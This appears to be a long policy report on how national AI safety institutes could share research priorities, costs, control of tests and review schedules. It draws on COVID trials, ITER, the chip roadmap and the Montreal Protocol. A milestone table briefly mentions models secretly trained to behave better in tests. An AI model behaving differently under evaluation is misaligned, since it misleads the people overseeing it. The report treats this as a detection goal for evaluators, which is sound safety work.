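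It did not prevent extensive duplication. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed 2,895 arms of COVID-19 treatment trials (groups of patients given the same treatment) and reported in 2021 that only about 5% were both randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer. Also in 2021, Cathrine Axfors and colleagues pooled 26 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine with 10,012 patients. Two trials, Solidarity and Britain's RECOVERY, supplied about two-thirds of those patients, and the other 24 trials averaged about 143 patients each.

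Running many small, uncoordinated studies is wasteful. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 20% to 15%. A trial needs about 900 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 in each arm, the chance is only about 10%. Eighteen trials of that size use as many patients as the large one, and most will miss the difference. Researchers can pool them afterwards, but only if the trials measured the same thing and the results were published. Studies of whether AI helps people carry out a dangerous task have the same problem, because they need human volunteers, who are expensive to recruit and supervise. Five institutes with 40 volunteers each would learn much more from one common protocol than from five different ones.

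The WHO had no authority over hospitals or national funders. A hospital could ignore Solidarity and run its own small trial, and its doctors would get their own publication. A list of priorities doesn't change that incentive, but a funder can change it by paying only for studies that join the common trial or fill a gap it leaves.

### Building the list

An AI agenda needs to be drawn up as quickly as the WHO's and with as much discipline as the reactor forum's. Drafters can save time by starting with the Singapore Consensus, the gaps listed in the two scientific reports and the Network's open questions, which would supply most of the candidates. A short open call could add problems that these sources miss, particularly from countries outside the Network. Each candidate should be a question that research could answer, such as "Can an evaluator run a secret test on a closed model without seeing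 its weights?", rather than a topic such as "secure infrastructure".

The next step is to score the candidate questions. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative developed a method for global health research in the 2000s that would work well. Many experts score each question separately against criteria fixed in advance, answering yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), and the organisers average the answers. Because the experts score alone, a famous scientist has no more influence than anyone else. The organisers also publish how far the experts agreed, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone was undecided or that half answered yes and half answered no, and these call for different responses. Tucker and colleagues would have had fewer criticisms of the UN panel if it had used a similar method.

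The table gives invented scores for four topics from the Singapore Consensus.

| Topic | Would inform a decision | Achievable in two years | Companies unlikely to do it | Safe to share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better measurement methods | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Secure access for outside testers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Monitoring agents after release | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
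| Drawing out rare dangerous capabilities | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.58 |

With equal weights, measurement methods come first. If informing a decision counts for 70% and the other three criteria for 10% each, monitoring agents leads with 0.79, followed by secure access with 0.78 and drawing out dangerous capabilities with 0.77, while measurement methods fall to last place with 0.69. The weights can therefore matter as much as the scores, so the signatories should agree on them before anyone sees a result. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is far too small to decide between topics, so sorting them into two or three bands would be more honest than ranking them.

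Drafters could set a minimum score for how safe a topic is to share. They shouldn't average this score with the others, because a high score for usefulness could then outweigh the danger of spreading a harmful method. A topic below the minimum, such as drawing out dangerous capabilities, might still go ahead among a few institutes that can protect the results.

Then the drafters work out which tasks depend on others. Suppose that agreeing terms of access with developers takes six months, building a secure testing system takes another 12, and a first joint double-blind test takes six more, for a total of 24 months. Work on measurement methods takes nine months and can run alongside the first two steps. It can slip by nine months without delaying the joint test, but every month lost on access terms delays everything after it. A minister with limited time should therefore focus on negotiating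 access with developers.

Each phase should end with a question whose answer could stop the work, as the reactor forum's viability phase does. If a prototype can't hide test items from the developer after 18 months, the institutes should try another design before inviting nine countries to use it.

Finally, every topic needs one lead institute that reports on progress and can ask the signatories to reassign the work if it falls behind. The reactor forum's steering committees show that several countries can share a topic, and France's withdrawal shows the value of naming a deputy. Who pays is a separate decision, but drafters should not name a lead that has no staff for the job.

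### Could an agreed agenda do harm?

AI safety is a young field, and a central list of priorities may narrow it too soon. Researchers follow funding, so a topic that committees overlook in 2027 may have no experts left in 2030. Committees also tend to favour methods their members already use. The COVID-19 trials give this worry some support. None of the first four treatments tested in the WHO's Solidarity trial did much to save lives. RECOVERY, a separate British trial, found that dexamethasone, a steroid the WHO was then advising doctors not to use routinely, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors would probably have learned this later if every hospital had joined Solidarity.

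The RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments was a large trial under a single protocol, and it succeeded where hundreds of small ones had failed. It was valuable because it tested a different idea properly. A shared AI agenda could make room for different ideas by having two institutes work on the most important problems with different methods, and by reserving perhaps a fifth of the money for proposals outside its list of priorities. Choosing among sound proposals by lottery would keep the committee's preferences out of that fifth. The list should also expire, since a ranking that made sense before the summer of 2026 might already be wrong. At present, without a shared agenda, the companies that employ many of the researchers have the most influence over what gets studied.

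A harder objection is that some safety research makes AI more powerful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly in the hope of making AI follow human wishes. The technique later helped turn language models into ChatGPT, which helped start the commercial race that many safety researchers now worry about. Song and colleagues limit their list to research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", though the two are hard to separate. An agent that makes fewer mistakes is safer on any one task, but people will also give it more tasks because it is more reliable.

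Developers would plausibly have found such techniques anyway, because they make products better, but that counts against putting public money into them, since the companies would pay. Governments do better to fund work that companies have little reason to do, such as comparing institutes' results or studying incidents across several developers. This work also has side effects, because a good test shows a developer what to improve. But Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investments, and compared with that, a public agenda on measurement is unlikely to speed up progress by much.

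The reply is weakest for research on elicitation, because evaluators need it to rule out dangerous abilities and developers can use it to sell a better product. The signatories can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. They could ask each lead to explain, before work begins, how the results might increase capabilities and who will see them. Scorers could then consider the answer, and an outside reviewer could check it again before publication, once the researchers know their results.

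## Dividing the work, the money and control over the tests

A lead institute needs staff and computers to finish a task, but it may still be unable to test a model if the developer refuses access. For each task, the signatories therefore have to settle who pays and who controls the resources the test needs. The institute that designs a test doesn't always control those resources. In the Network's third joint exercise, for example, Kenya's institute wrote test tasks that Singapore's ran.

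### Three ways to share the cost

If each government pays for its own part of the work, nobody has to negotiate a joint budget. The Network's exercises appear to have worked this way. This arrangement is quick, but rich institutes end up doing most of the work and making most of the decisions.

Governments can instead pay into a common fund, which a central body spends. The members of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, contribute in proportion to national income, and CERN orders most of its accelerator parts itself. A central body can move money to a task that is running late, but parliaments often prefer to spend at home, and members quarrel over their shares.

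A contribution in kind is a finished part, a service or staff time that a member supplies in place of money. The spending goes to the member's own companies, which also learn how to do the work. But if a part arrives late or faulty, the central body can't easily buy another, because it never received the money. For AI, an institute could contribute translated test items and a cloud company could contribute computing time.

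### What ITER shows about paying in parts

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, relies heavily on contributions in kind. Its members are the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe covers almost half of the construction costs and the other six split the rest equally, according to ITER (2026). The American Institute of Physics reported that the US share is 9.09%, which leaves about 45.5% for Europe. Members deliver little of this as money, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each has a domestic agency that orders its parts and sends them to the site.

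ITER's members wanted know-how as well as a reactor, so six of them made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) lists the conditions Congress set in 2005 for American participation. American companies had to make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology parts. The United States had to receive all the data, and its researchers had to be able to propose and carry out a fair share of the experiments. Congress also refused to pay for cost overruns on parts made in other countries.

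ITER's first plan had construction ending in 2016 and experiments starting in 2020, at a cost of about $10 billion after adjusting for inflation. A 2016 plan moved the end of construction to 2025 and full operation to 2035, and added $5.2 billion. In 2024 ITER moved full operation to 2039 and added another $5.2 billion. The estimated cost of the American part had already grown faster. AIP reported that it rose from $1.122 billion in 2005 to $3.915 billion in 2014, while the completion date slipped from 2013 to 2032.

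ITER's total cost is hard to establish. When ITER announced its latest delay, its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, declined to give a total because in-kind funding is so complex, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The Congressional Research Service's estimates add up to about $20 billion, but it also equates $2.9 billion of American contributions with about 9% of the total cost, which would imply about $32 billion.

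Reviewers have mostly blamed management and design. *Fusion Energy* (2014), by Congress's auditors at GAO, attributed part of the American cost increase to hardware estimates that rose as the designs matured. GAO also found that the Department of Energy could not set a reliable plan, partly because its dates depended on an unreliable international schedule. An American consulting firm assessed ITER's management in 2013, and the members accepted all its recommendations, according to Fusion Power Associates. ITER wrote in its 2014 annual report that the resulting reforms included coordination between the central organisation and the seven domestic agencies. In 2015 a new director-general created a joint board with the agencies and a common reserve fund.

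These reviews suggest that dividing the project made it harder to manage, but they don't prove that contributions in kind caused the delays. They could have contributed, since a late part from one member holds up everyone whose parts come afterwards, and in 2022 ITER found that sections of the reactor vessel did not match well enough to weld. But ITER has blamed Covid-19 and the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before, both of which would also have affected a project with a common fund. Changing the reactor's inner wall from beryllium to tungsten will alone cost about $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

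The project has gone better recently. Under the 2024 plan, the reactor starts operating in 2034 with deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and reaches full plasma current in 2036. Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture ITER was designed for, follows in 2039. ITER (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of this schedule and had spent less than planned. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the vessel's nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and the last should follow in about a year. This is encouraging, but the schedule is only two years old, so the project has had little time to fall behind it.

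AI institutes don't need to depend on one another as much as ITER's members do, because a second institute can keep a copy of a test and run it if the first drops out. Building a spare reactor vessel for ITER would be very expensive.

### Design authority and infrastructure authority

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power over a test. Design authority is the power to define the harms, tasks and measures, decide how to score results, and write up the findings. It includes framework authority (setting the rules) and content authority (supplying tasks, data or translations under someone else's rules). Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access the test depends on.

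The researchers judge infrastructure authority by whether a provider can withdraw a resource while the project is running. They count a foundation grant as the evaluator's own for the period it covers, but free credits from a cloud company as partly the evaluator's own at best. They then look at the terms of access, whether the resources are adequate, and how independent the evaluator is as a result.

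They applied this framework to twelve African projects run between late 2022 and the end of 2025. African teams led the design in eight projects and ran models in six of those, but only two of the six achieved high independence. One was a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which needed about 20 hours on high-end processors, paid for by a foundation grant. The other was a South African study of the sentiment of tweets in five languages, whose team used university computers, paid for some cloud services and relied on volunteers to label the tweets.

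The remaining four depended at least partly on resources they didn't control, such as free credits. One team, which included several OpenAI employees, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from the company. The results could still be right, but such a team can't be sure of repeating the test if OpenAI dislikes the findings.

More computing power would not have made every team independent. In a study of ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, a team in Barcelona did the whole analysis on a single consumer graphics card. The African hospitals supplied images and had staff credited as co-authors, but had no documented part in the design or analysis.

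Design authority alone never gave a team more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also chose projects with enough public documentation to analyse, so the twelve projects aren't a representative sample. For drafters, the framework is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of what causes independence.

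### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

To find out whether the same division exists among richer countries, Adan and colleagues coded the role of every member institute in the Network's three published exercises, which gave 29 records. Seven have no documented role because the report on the 2024 pilot names only its three leads, so the table covers the other 22.

| Institute | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led all or part |
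|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 roles | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 roles | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 roles | 2 of 2 | None |
| Japan | 1 of 2 roles | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 roles | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 roles | 2 of 2 | None |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 roles | 1 of 2 | None |
| European Union | 1 of 2 roles | None | None |
| Kenya | None of 2 roles | 1 of 2 | None |
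| Canada | None of 2 roles | None | None |

Every institute that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it. Institutes ran models in only five of the 14 roles where they did not lead.

Kenya's part in the design grew between the two exercises. In the February 2025 exercise, its staff marked responses in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. By July they had also built ten new tasks, with tools, on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only Kenya and France contributed new tasks without leading the exercise. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Of the four institutes that helped design the July exercise without leading it, only Kenya has no record of running a model.

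There is no record of Canada running a model either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models. They may have agreed to specialise in languages, or they may have run tests that the reports don't mention, since reports like these tend to describe the leads' work most fully. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could settle the question.

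People who speak a language are the most likely to notice when an automated judge makes a mistake in it, and this is a better argument for sharing control than the results of the July exercise. Those who argue for sharing control also note that the automated judges in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India isn't a Network member, and Kenya had little control over the scoring tools. But the link between control and reliability may be a coincidence. In the February exercise, the automated judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, although Japan co-led that exercise, and Kiswahili was among the languages with the least disagreement.

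### What the institutes can spend

ITER's equal shares would not suit the Network, because its members' budgets differ too much. Britain's institute has put its funding at £66 million a year. The American institute gets about $10 million a year, and Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some institutes also get computing power or staff from other parts of government. But if ten members split a £10 million fund equally, each would pay £1 million, which is about 1.5% of the British institute's yearly budget, roughly 13% of the American one's and nearly a fifth of the Canadian one's.

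Money doesn't guarantee access to models either. Britain's public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Testing takes much less power than training, so Isambard-AI may be enough to test open models. But closed models run on their developers' servers, and Britain hosts no frontier developer. The paper concludes that Britain can't secure continued access to American frontier models on its own, and reports that a withdrawal in June 2026 affected British users like everyone else. So even Britain's institute, which has the largest known budget, lacks full control of the infrastructure that runs the most important models.

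Nobody appears to have published a ranking of countries by their capacity to evaluate frontier models in 2026. The closest thing is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly in Beijing, which assessed how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI but warns against reading it as a ranking. It found relatively stable arrangements for safety research in 11 countries and for controlling the deployment of risky systems in only five. Fewer than 40% had such arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. High-income countries were better prepared overall. The assessment relied on public information, so a country that tests models in secret would look less capable than it is.

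### Joint funds

Britain's institute already leads the Alignment Project, a fund that several countries and companies support. It began in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its first partners included the Canadian institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which offered computing time. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had reached £27 million and awarded its first 60 grants to projects in eight countries.

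The fund combines money with contributions in kind, and one institute manages it, so it could start without a treaty or a new organisation. The fund shows that a small group can pay for shared research quickly. But some of the money comes from developers whose models the researchers may want to criticise. OpenAI alone promised £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. That may be acceptable for general research, but the money for a test that could restrict OpenAI's next release should come from governments, or at least from a fund in which no developer can influence individual grants.

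Other proposals aim to include poorer countries. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposes a trust fund to help governments, researchers and civil society groups with little money take part in international talks. It would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fund, which helps experts from developing countries attend the panel's meetings. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a much larger Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to help countries build skills, data and computing capacity.

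A travel fund would be cheap, and people who can't afford to attend meetings can hardly influence decisions, but the fund would not enable them to run tests. Kenya already takes part in the Network's work, yet Adan and colleagues found that its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computers of its own. They recommend multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and a say in priorities. All twelve African projects they studied relied on time-limited resources, so none had secured the means to test the next generation of models.

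A trust fund could cover travel from a small yearly budget and pay for staff and computing through grants of three to five years. The recipient, rather than the donor, should choose the cloud company. Otherwise the money could become another form of free credits that a provider controls.

### Should every institute be able to repeat every test?

Specialisation saves money and uses scarce skills well. Few countries have staff who are cleared to work on nuclear weapons, for example, and developers may accept sharing a sensitive model with two institutes but not with ten. But nobody else can check a specialist's work. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes found software faults because three teams ran the same test. A specialist can also leave, and the United States' absence from the third exercise shows that this is a practical concern.

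The total cost depends on how much work the institutes repeat. Suppose a test costs £500,000 to build and £50,000 to run. If ten institutes each build and run their own version, they spend £5.5 million. If one institute does everything, it spends £550,000. If one builds the test, the total is £1 million if all ten run it and £650,000 if only three do. Checking a result with an existing test costs much less than building the test again, although an institute that has never run such tests would first have to hire and train people.

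Members do not all need to repeat every test in full, but relying on a single institute is a poor way to save money. A reasonable minimum is for every member to run one common test on an open model each year, which would keep its staff in practice. For each closed model or sensitive subject, at least two institutes should be able to run the full test. Members could still specialise in languages or task design, as long as they chose that role and could change it later.

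### What the roadmap has to fix

The roadmap needs to settle six things for each task. The example below uses invented figures for a yearly test of whether AI agents resist fraud.

| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | One institute, and the decisions it may take alone | Singapore writes the protocol and runs the main test |
| Deputy | An institute that can run the test without the lead | Kenya sets the scoring for Kiswahili, repeats 20% of the tasks each year and takes over if Singapore withdraws |
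| Budget | The amount, the payers, the period and who covers overruns | £650,000 a year for three years from a common fund, with 10% held in reserve |
| Compute | Whose machines, how many hours, and who can cut them off | Separate accounts for both institutes, paid for a year in advance |
| Model access | The version, safeguard settings and length of access | The same version for both institutes, unchanged for 30 days |
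| Rights to publish | Who may publish, when, and who may reuse the test | Either institute may publish after a ten-day check for dangerous details, and both may keep using the tasks |

A deputy institute needs to practise running the test, because one that has only read the protocol will probably discover missing files and undocumented settings on the day it takes over. Repeating part of the test every year would reveal these problems while the lead institute can still answer questions.

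The signatories can still accept contributions in kind, but they should set a delivery date for each one and describe it precisely enough to tell whether it is complete. For instance, if a promised set of Kiswahili tasks is more than two months late, the coordinator could use the reserve to hire someone else, an option ITER's central body rarely had.

Model access is the hardest item to guarantee, because governments would be promising something that belongs to a company. Unless the developer's home country can require access by law, the signatories need a written agreement with the developer before they schedule the test. The agreement should bar the developer from ending access because of an unfavourable result, and require it to give access to the deputy institute as well as the lead. Otherwise a developer could prevent a second test by refusing to deal with the institute that would run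 it.

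## Setting milestones and revising the document

A team with a lead institute, a budget and access to models can still spend a year building a test that every new model passes by the time the test is ready. Drafters therefore need milestones that outsiders can check and a way to revise the document as models improve. The chip industry and the governments that protect the ozone layer both revised shared plans for decades, in quite different ways.

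### The semiconductor roadmap

A new generation of computer chips needs new machines, chemicals and designs from dozens of companies, all ready at about the same time. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association published the first of several national roadmaps to help these companies plan for the same dates. Its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the first International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) appeared in 1999. Industry associations, not governments, ran the ITRS, although government research organisations supplied some of the experts.

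By 2011, 17 working groups were each writing a chapter of the semiconductor industry's roadmap, on a subject such as lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon (ITRS, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Executive Summary*, 2011). Their tables gave numerical targets for every year up to 2026. For one common type of memory chip, the target for half the spacing between metal lines was 36 nanometres in 2011, 20 in 2016 and 6.3 in 2026. The groups counted a target as met once the first company had the technology in production and had its customers' approval to ship the product.

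Colours in the tables showed how confident the experts were. White meant that manufacturers had a workable solution and were refining it. Yellow meant that they knew of a solution but still had to develop it. A separate mark showed where a temporary workaround would do at first. Red meant that nobody knew of a solution that could be manufactured, and engineers called these entries the "Red Brick Wall". ITRS stated that red numbers were warnings, not targets. The experts expected the industry to reach some of them late and never reach others. In the early 2000s most of the red entries were no more than five years away, according to ITRS, but manufacturers kept shrinking chips.

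The working groups published a full edition in odd years and corrected the tables in even years, so outdated numbers rarely lasted long. In 2011, for example, chipmakers announced production of a new kind of transistor four years ahead of its target date, and the groups planned to address the consequences in the 2012 update. The groups had also dropped their best-known indicator, the "technology node", because different kinds of chip were shrinking at different rates and a single number had become misleading.

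The 2015 edition of the semiconductor roadmap was the last. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) attributed the decision to end it to changing research needs and technical challenges. By then only a handful of companies could afford to make the most advanced chips, so there was probably less to coordinate in public. The engineers' association IEEE publishes a successor, and the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition* (2020) extends the work to data centres and quantum computing.

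### Did it cause the progress it forecast?

Many people have called the roadmap a self-fulfilling prophecy, and ITRS partly agreed, since companies compared their progress towards the targets with one another's. The economist Kenneth Flamm tried to estimate this effect in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009). He reports that SEMATECH, an American research consortium, set out in 1992 to cut the time between chip generations from three years to two, and made the roadmap central to that plan. The 1994 edition still assumed three years between generations, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year pace.

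Microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by about 62% a year over the next four years. Flamm attributes roughly half of the decline to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the faster cycle, which would then explain about 8–17% of the total. He considers this an underestimate because smaller parts also make chips run faster. But the roadmap was only one possible cause of the faster cycle, because global competition was also increasing. Flamm was also not a neutral observer, since as a government official he had helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies.

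The roadmap can't have started the trend, because chips had been improving exponentially for decades before 1992. Companies already planned around Moore's law, the forecast by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. The forecast seems so accurate partly because it was revised. Mollick (2006) points out that in 1965 Moore predicted a doubling every year, and in 1975 a doubling every two years, so the industry was following a series of different laws. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* describes others' view that such progress was more or less inevitable, which draws on similar trends in solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing.

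On balance the roadmap probably helped raise the pace, because a company that makes one machine can invest with more confidence when it knows the other machines will be ready. It also helped some companies more than others. Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore and his associates set up the roadmaps to steer the industry's direction and speed, and that this made Intel more competitive.

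This history should make governments careful about what they put on a timetable. Chip companies repeatedly called for a return to the slower cycle because the two-year pace hurt their profits, but Flamm explains that no company could risk slowing down when its rivals might not. If an AI roadmap listed the year in which models should reach some capability, developers might treat it as a date to beat. Its milestones should instead describe what testers can do. The invented examples below use the chip industry's colours.

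| Milestone | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes whose scores on a common open model agree within their stated uncertainty | 4 | 8 | White |
| Days from getting access to a closed model to a result that a second institute has confirmed | 60 | 30 | Yellow |
| Share of models secretly trained to behave better in tests that evaluators correctly identify | 70% | 90% | Red |

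A minister can see from the red entry that good behaviour in a test may not yet be much reassurance, and a research funder can see where money is needed. Someone outside the institute responsible for a milestone should assign its colour, because the institute will be tempted to choose yellow.

### How the Montreal Protocol changes itself

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, includes a schedule for reviewing its controls. *Article 6* of the treaty, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts and decide their membership and terms of reference. The panels have a year to report. According to UNEP, there are three panels, which cover the science, the environmental effects,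 and technology and economics. UNEP's *Decision IV/13* added yearly reports on technical progress, so the parties can learn about a cheaper substitute without waiting four years.

The parties can then change the rules in one of two ways. An adjustment changes how much of a listed substance countries may produce or use, and by when, without new ratification. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, they may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, as long as that vote includes a majority of the developing countries covered by the treaty's special provisions and a majority of the other parties.

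That last condition replaced an earlier requirement that the countries in the two-thirds majority account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances. The old rule gave the biggest consumers extra weight. Under the amendment text from UNEP, each of the two groups has a veto instead.

An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice, according to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Parliaments don't vote again because their countries accepted this procedure when they joined the treaty. Other changes, such as adding a new group of chemicals, require an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed in October 2016 to add a group of powerful greenhouse gases, and the amendment took effect in January 2019.

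UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the adjustments that the parties have made regularly since 1990. In September 2007 they sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, chemicals that had replaced more harmful ones in refrigerators and air conditioners. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* froze developing countries' production and consumption in 2013 at the average of their 2009 and 2010 levels. Developed countries had to phase the chemicals out by 2020, ten years earlier than before, and developing countries by 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treaty aims to protect ozone*. The parties did not need to vote, and EPA's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* quotes President George W. Bush as saying that developed and developing nations had reached consensus. The voting rule may still matter when nobody uses it, because a government that knows it could lose a vote has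 a reason to compromise.

The new schedule became binding on 14 May 2008, about eight months after the meeting. IISD (2008) linked the decision to a recent rise in HCFC production in developing countries, which a UN climate programme had unintentionally encouraged. The parties could respond quickly because they already met regularly and had an agreed procedure.

### How long an AI test stays useful

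FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for a later model, GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, about 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Under a four-year review cycle, the parties could have kept using the test for almost three more years.

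The first and last scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 and kept only 43 of the original 50 in this tier. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and their solutions. That doesn't seem to explain the rise in scores, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 55% of the problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the others.

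A test can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, came out in August 2024 after human reviewers had checked it, and developers used it widely to advertise their models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole set, had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. Some of the tasks had also appeared in leading models' training data. For a year and a half, small differences between high scores may have reflected faults in the test or models having memorized answers.

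### How often to review

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. The table shows this growth for three doubling times.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times | 116 times |
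| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

If task length doubles every four months, a model that can do one-hour tasks today could do tasks of about three hours in six months, a working day in a year and more than a working week in two years. The Montreal Protocol's procedure would be far too slow. Parties convene the panels a year before an assessment, and any adjustment then takes six months to come into force. Over those 18 months, task length would grow about 23-fold.

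Estimates of the doubling time vary. Anthropic estimated roughly four months in June 2026, and the AI Security Institute estimates five months for cyber tasks. In January, METR had calculated about three months using data since 2024 and more than six using data since 2019. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest models are the hardest to place on the trend. A task can also be long without being dangerous.

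Drafters can convert any estimate of the doubling time, *d* months, into a review interval. To replace a test before task length has grown by a factor *G*, they have *d* × log₂*G* months. For a tripling, that is about 6 months if task length doubles every four months, 11 if it doubles every seven and 19 if it doubles every year. Slower growth would therefore justify yearly reviews, which cost less and leave more time to compare results from the same test.

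These intervals include the time needed to write the new test. If that took five months, as the Network's guidance did, institutes could use the test for only about six weeks before the tripling at the four-month pace. They can gain time by writing the next version while the current one is in use, or by including tasks that are much too hard for today's models. If the hardest tasks are 16 times as long as those the best models can do, the models will take 16 months to catch up, even at the four-month pace.

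Until the trend is clearer, a review every six months seems sensible. A late review would leave governments relying on a test that no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, which is worse than losing a few weeks of staff time to an unnecessary review. The signatories could write the formula into the document and update the doubling time each year, so a slowdown would lengthen the interval without a new negotiation.

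### Fixed dates, triggers and expiry clauses

A fixed review date is hard to ignore, and staff can plan for it, but it may fall at the wrong time. If a developer releases a much stronger model the week after a review, the signatories have to wait almost six months for the next one. If nothing has changed since the last review, they meet for no reason.

Under a trigger clause, a review starts when something specific happens. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments agreed on conventions on early warning and mutual assistance within five months, so a shock can make them move fast. But they had to wait for a disaster, and they had no agreed point at which to act. Drafters of an AI roadmap could name the events in advance:

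- A model scores above 80% on the test.
- Institutes find faults in more than 5% of a random sample of its tasks.
- A model that passed causes an incident of the kind the test was meant to predict.

Someone also has to declare that the event triggering a review has happened. If every government had to agree, the home country of an embarrassed developer could block the review. A government that could act alone might demand reviews just to delay results it disliked. Requiring a joint declaration from any two institutes in different countries would make both kinds of abuse harder.

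An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless the signatories renew it. This is the strongest protection against neglect, because an old rule lapses if nobody acts. Useful agreements can lapse too. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. An AI roadmap shouldn't risk its main text this way, but individual tests could expire after a year.

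The drafters have to decide what happens if a test expires before its replacement is ready. If the developer's duties lapse too, any developer or government that dislikes the threshold has a reason to delay the replacement. If the model counts as untested and needs an outside evaluation before release, developers will want the replacement finished quickly, although a government that wants to slow them down may not. A single three-month extension would limit the harm from unintentional delays.

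These methods work well together because a review every six months catches slow changes, triggers deal with sudden ones, and the expiry date matters only if both fail.

### What diplomats and experts may change

Reviews every six months are practical only if most of them don't require renegotiating the political agreement. Drafters can put lasting commitments in a main text and details in annexes, with a different revision procedure for each.

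| Part | Contents | Who changes it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Aims, members, duties, funding and voting rules | Governments | By consensus, with a review every four years |
| Threshold annex | The capabilities that matter, the level that counts as too high, and the action that follows | Governments, after advice from the institutes | By qualified majority, once a year |
| Test annex | Test versions, tools, number of runs and scoring rules | The institutes | Every six months, with 30 days for governments to object |

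The two annexes overlap more than the table shows, because a change to a test can also change how easily a model reaches the threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold was 3 successes in 40 runs of a simulated network attack. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about a 99% chance of reaching it. If the institutes replace the attack with a more realistic and harder one, on which the same model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance falls to about 32%. The institutes may have good technical reasons, but they would also be relaxing a rule that governments negotiated, without any vote on the change.

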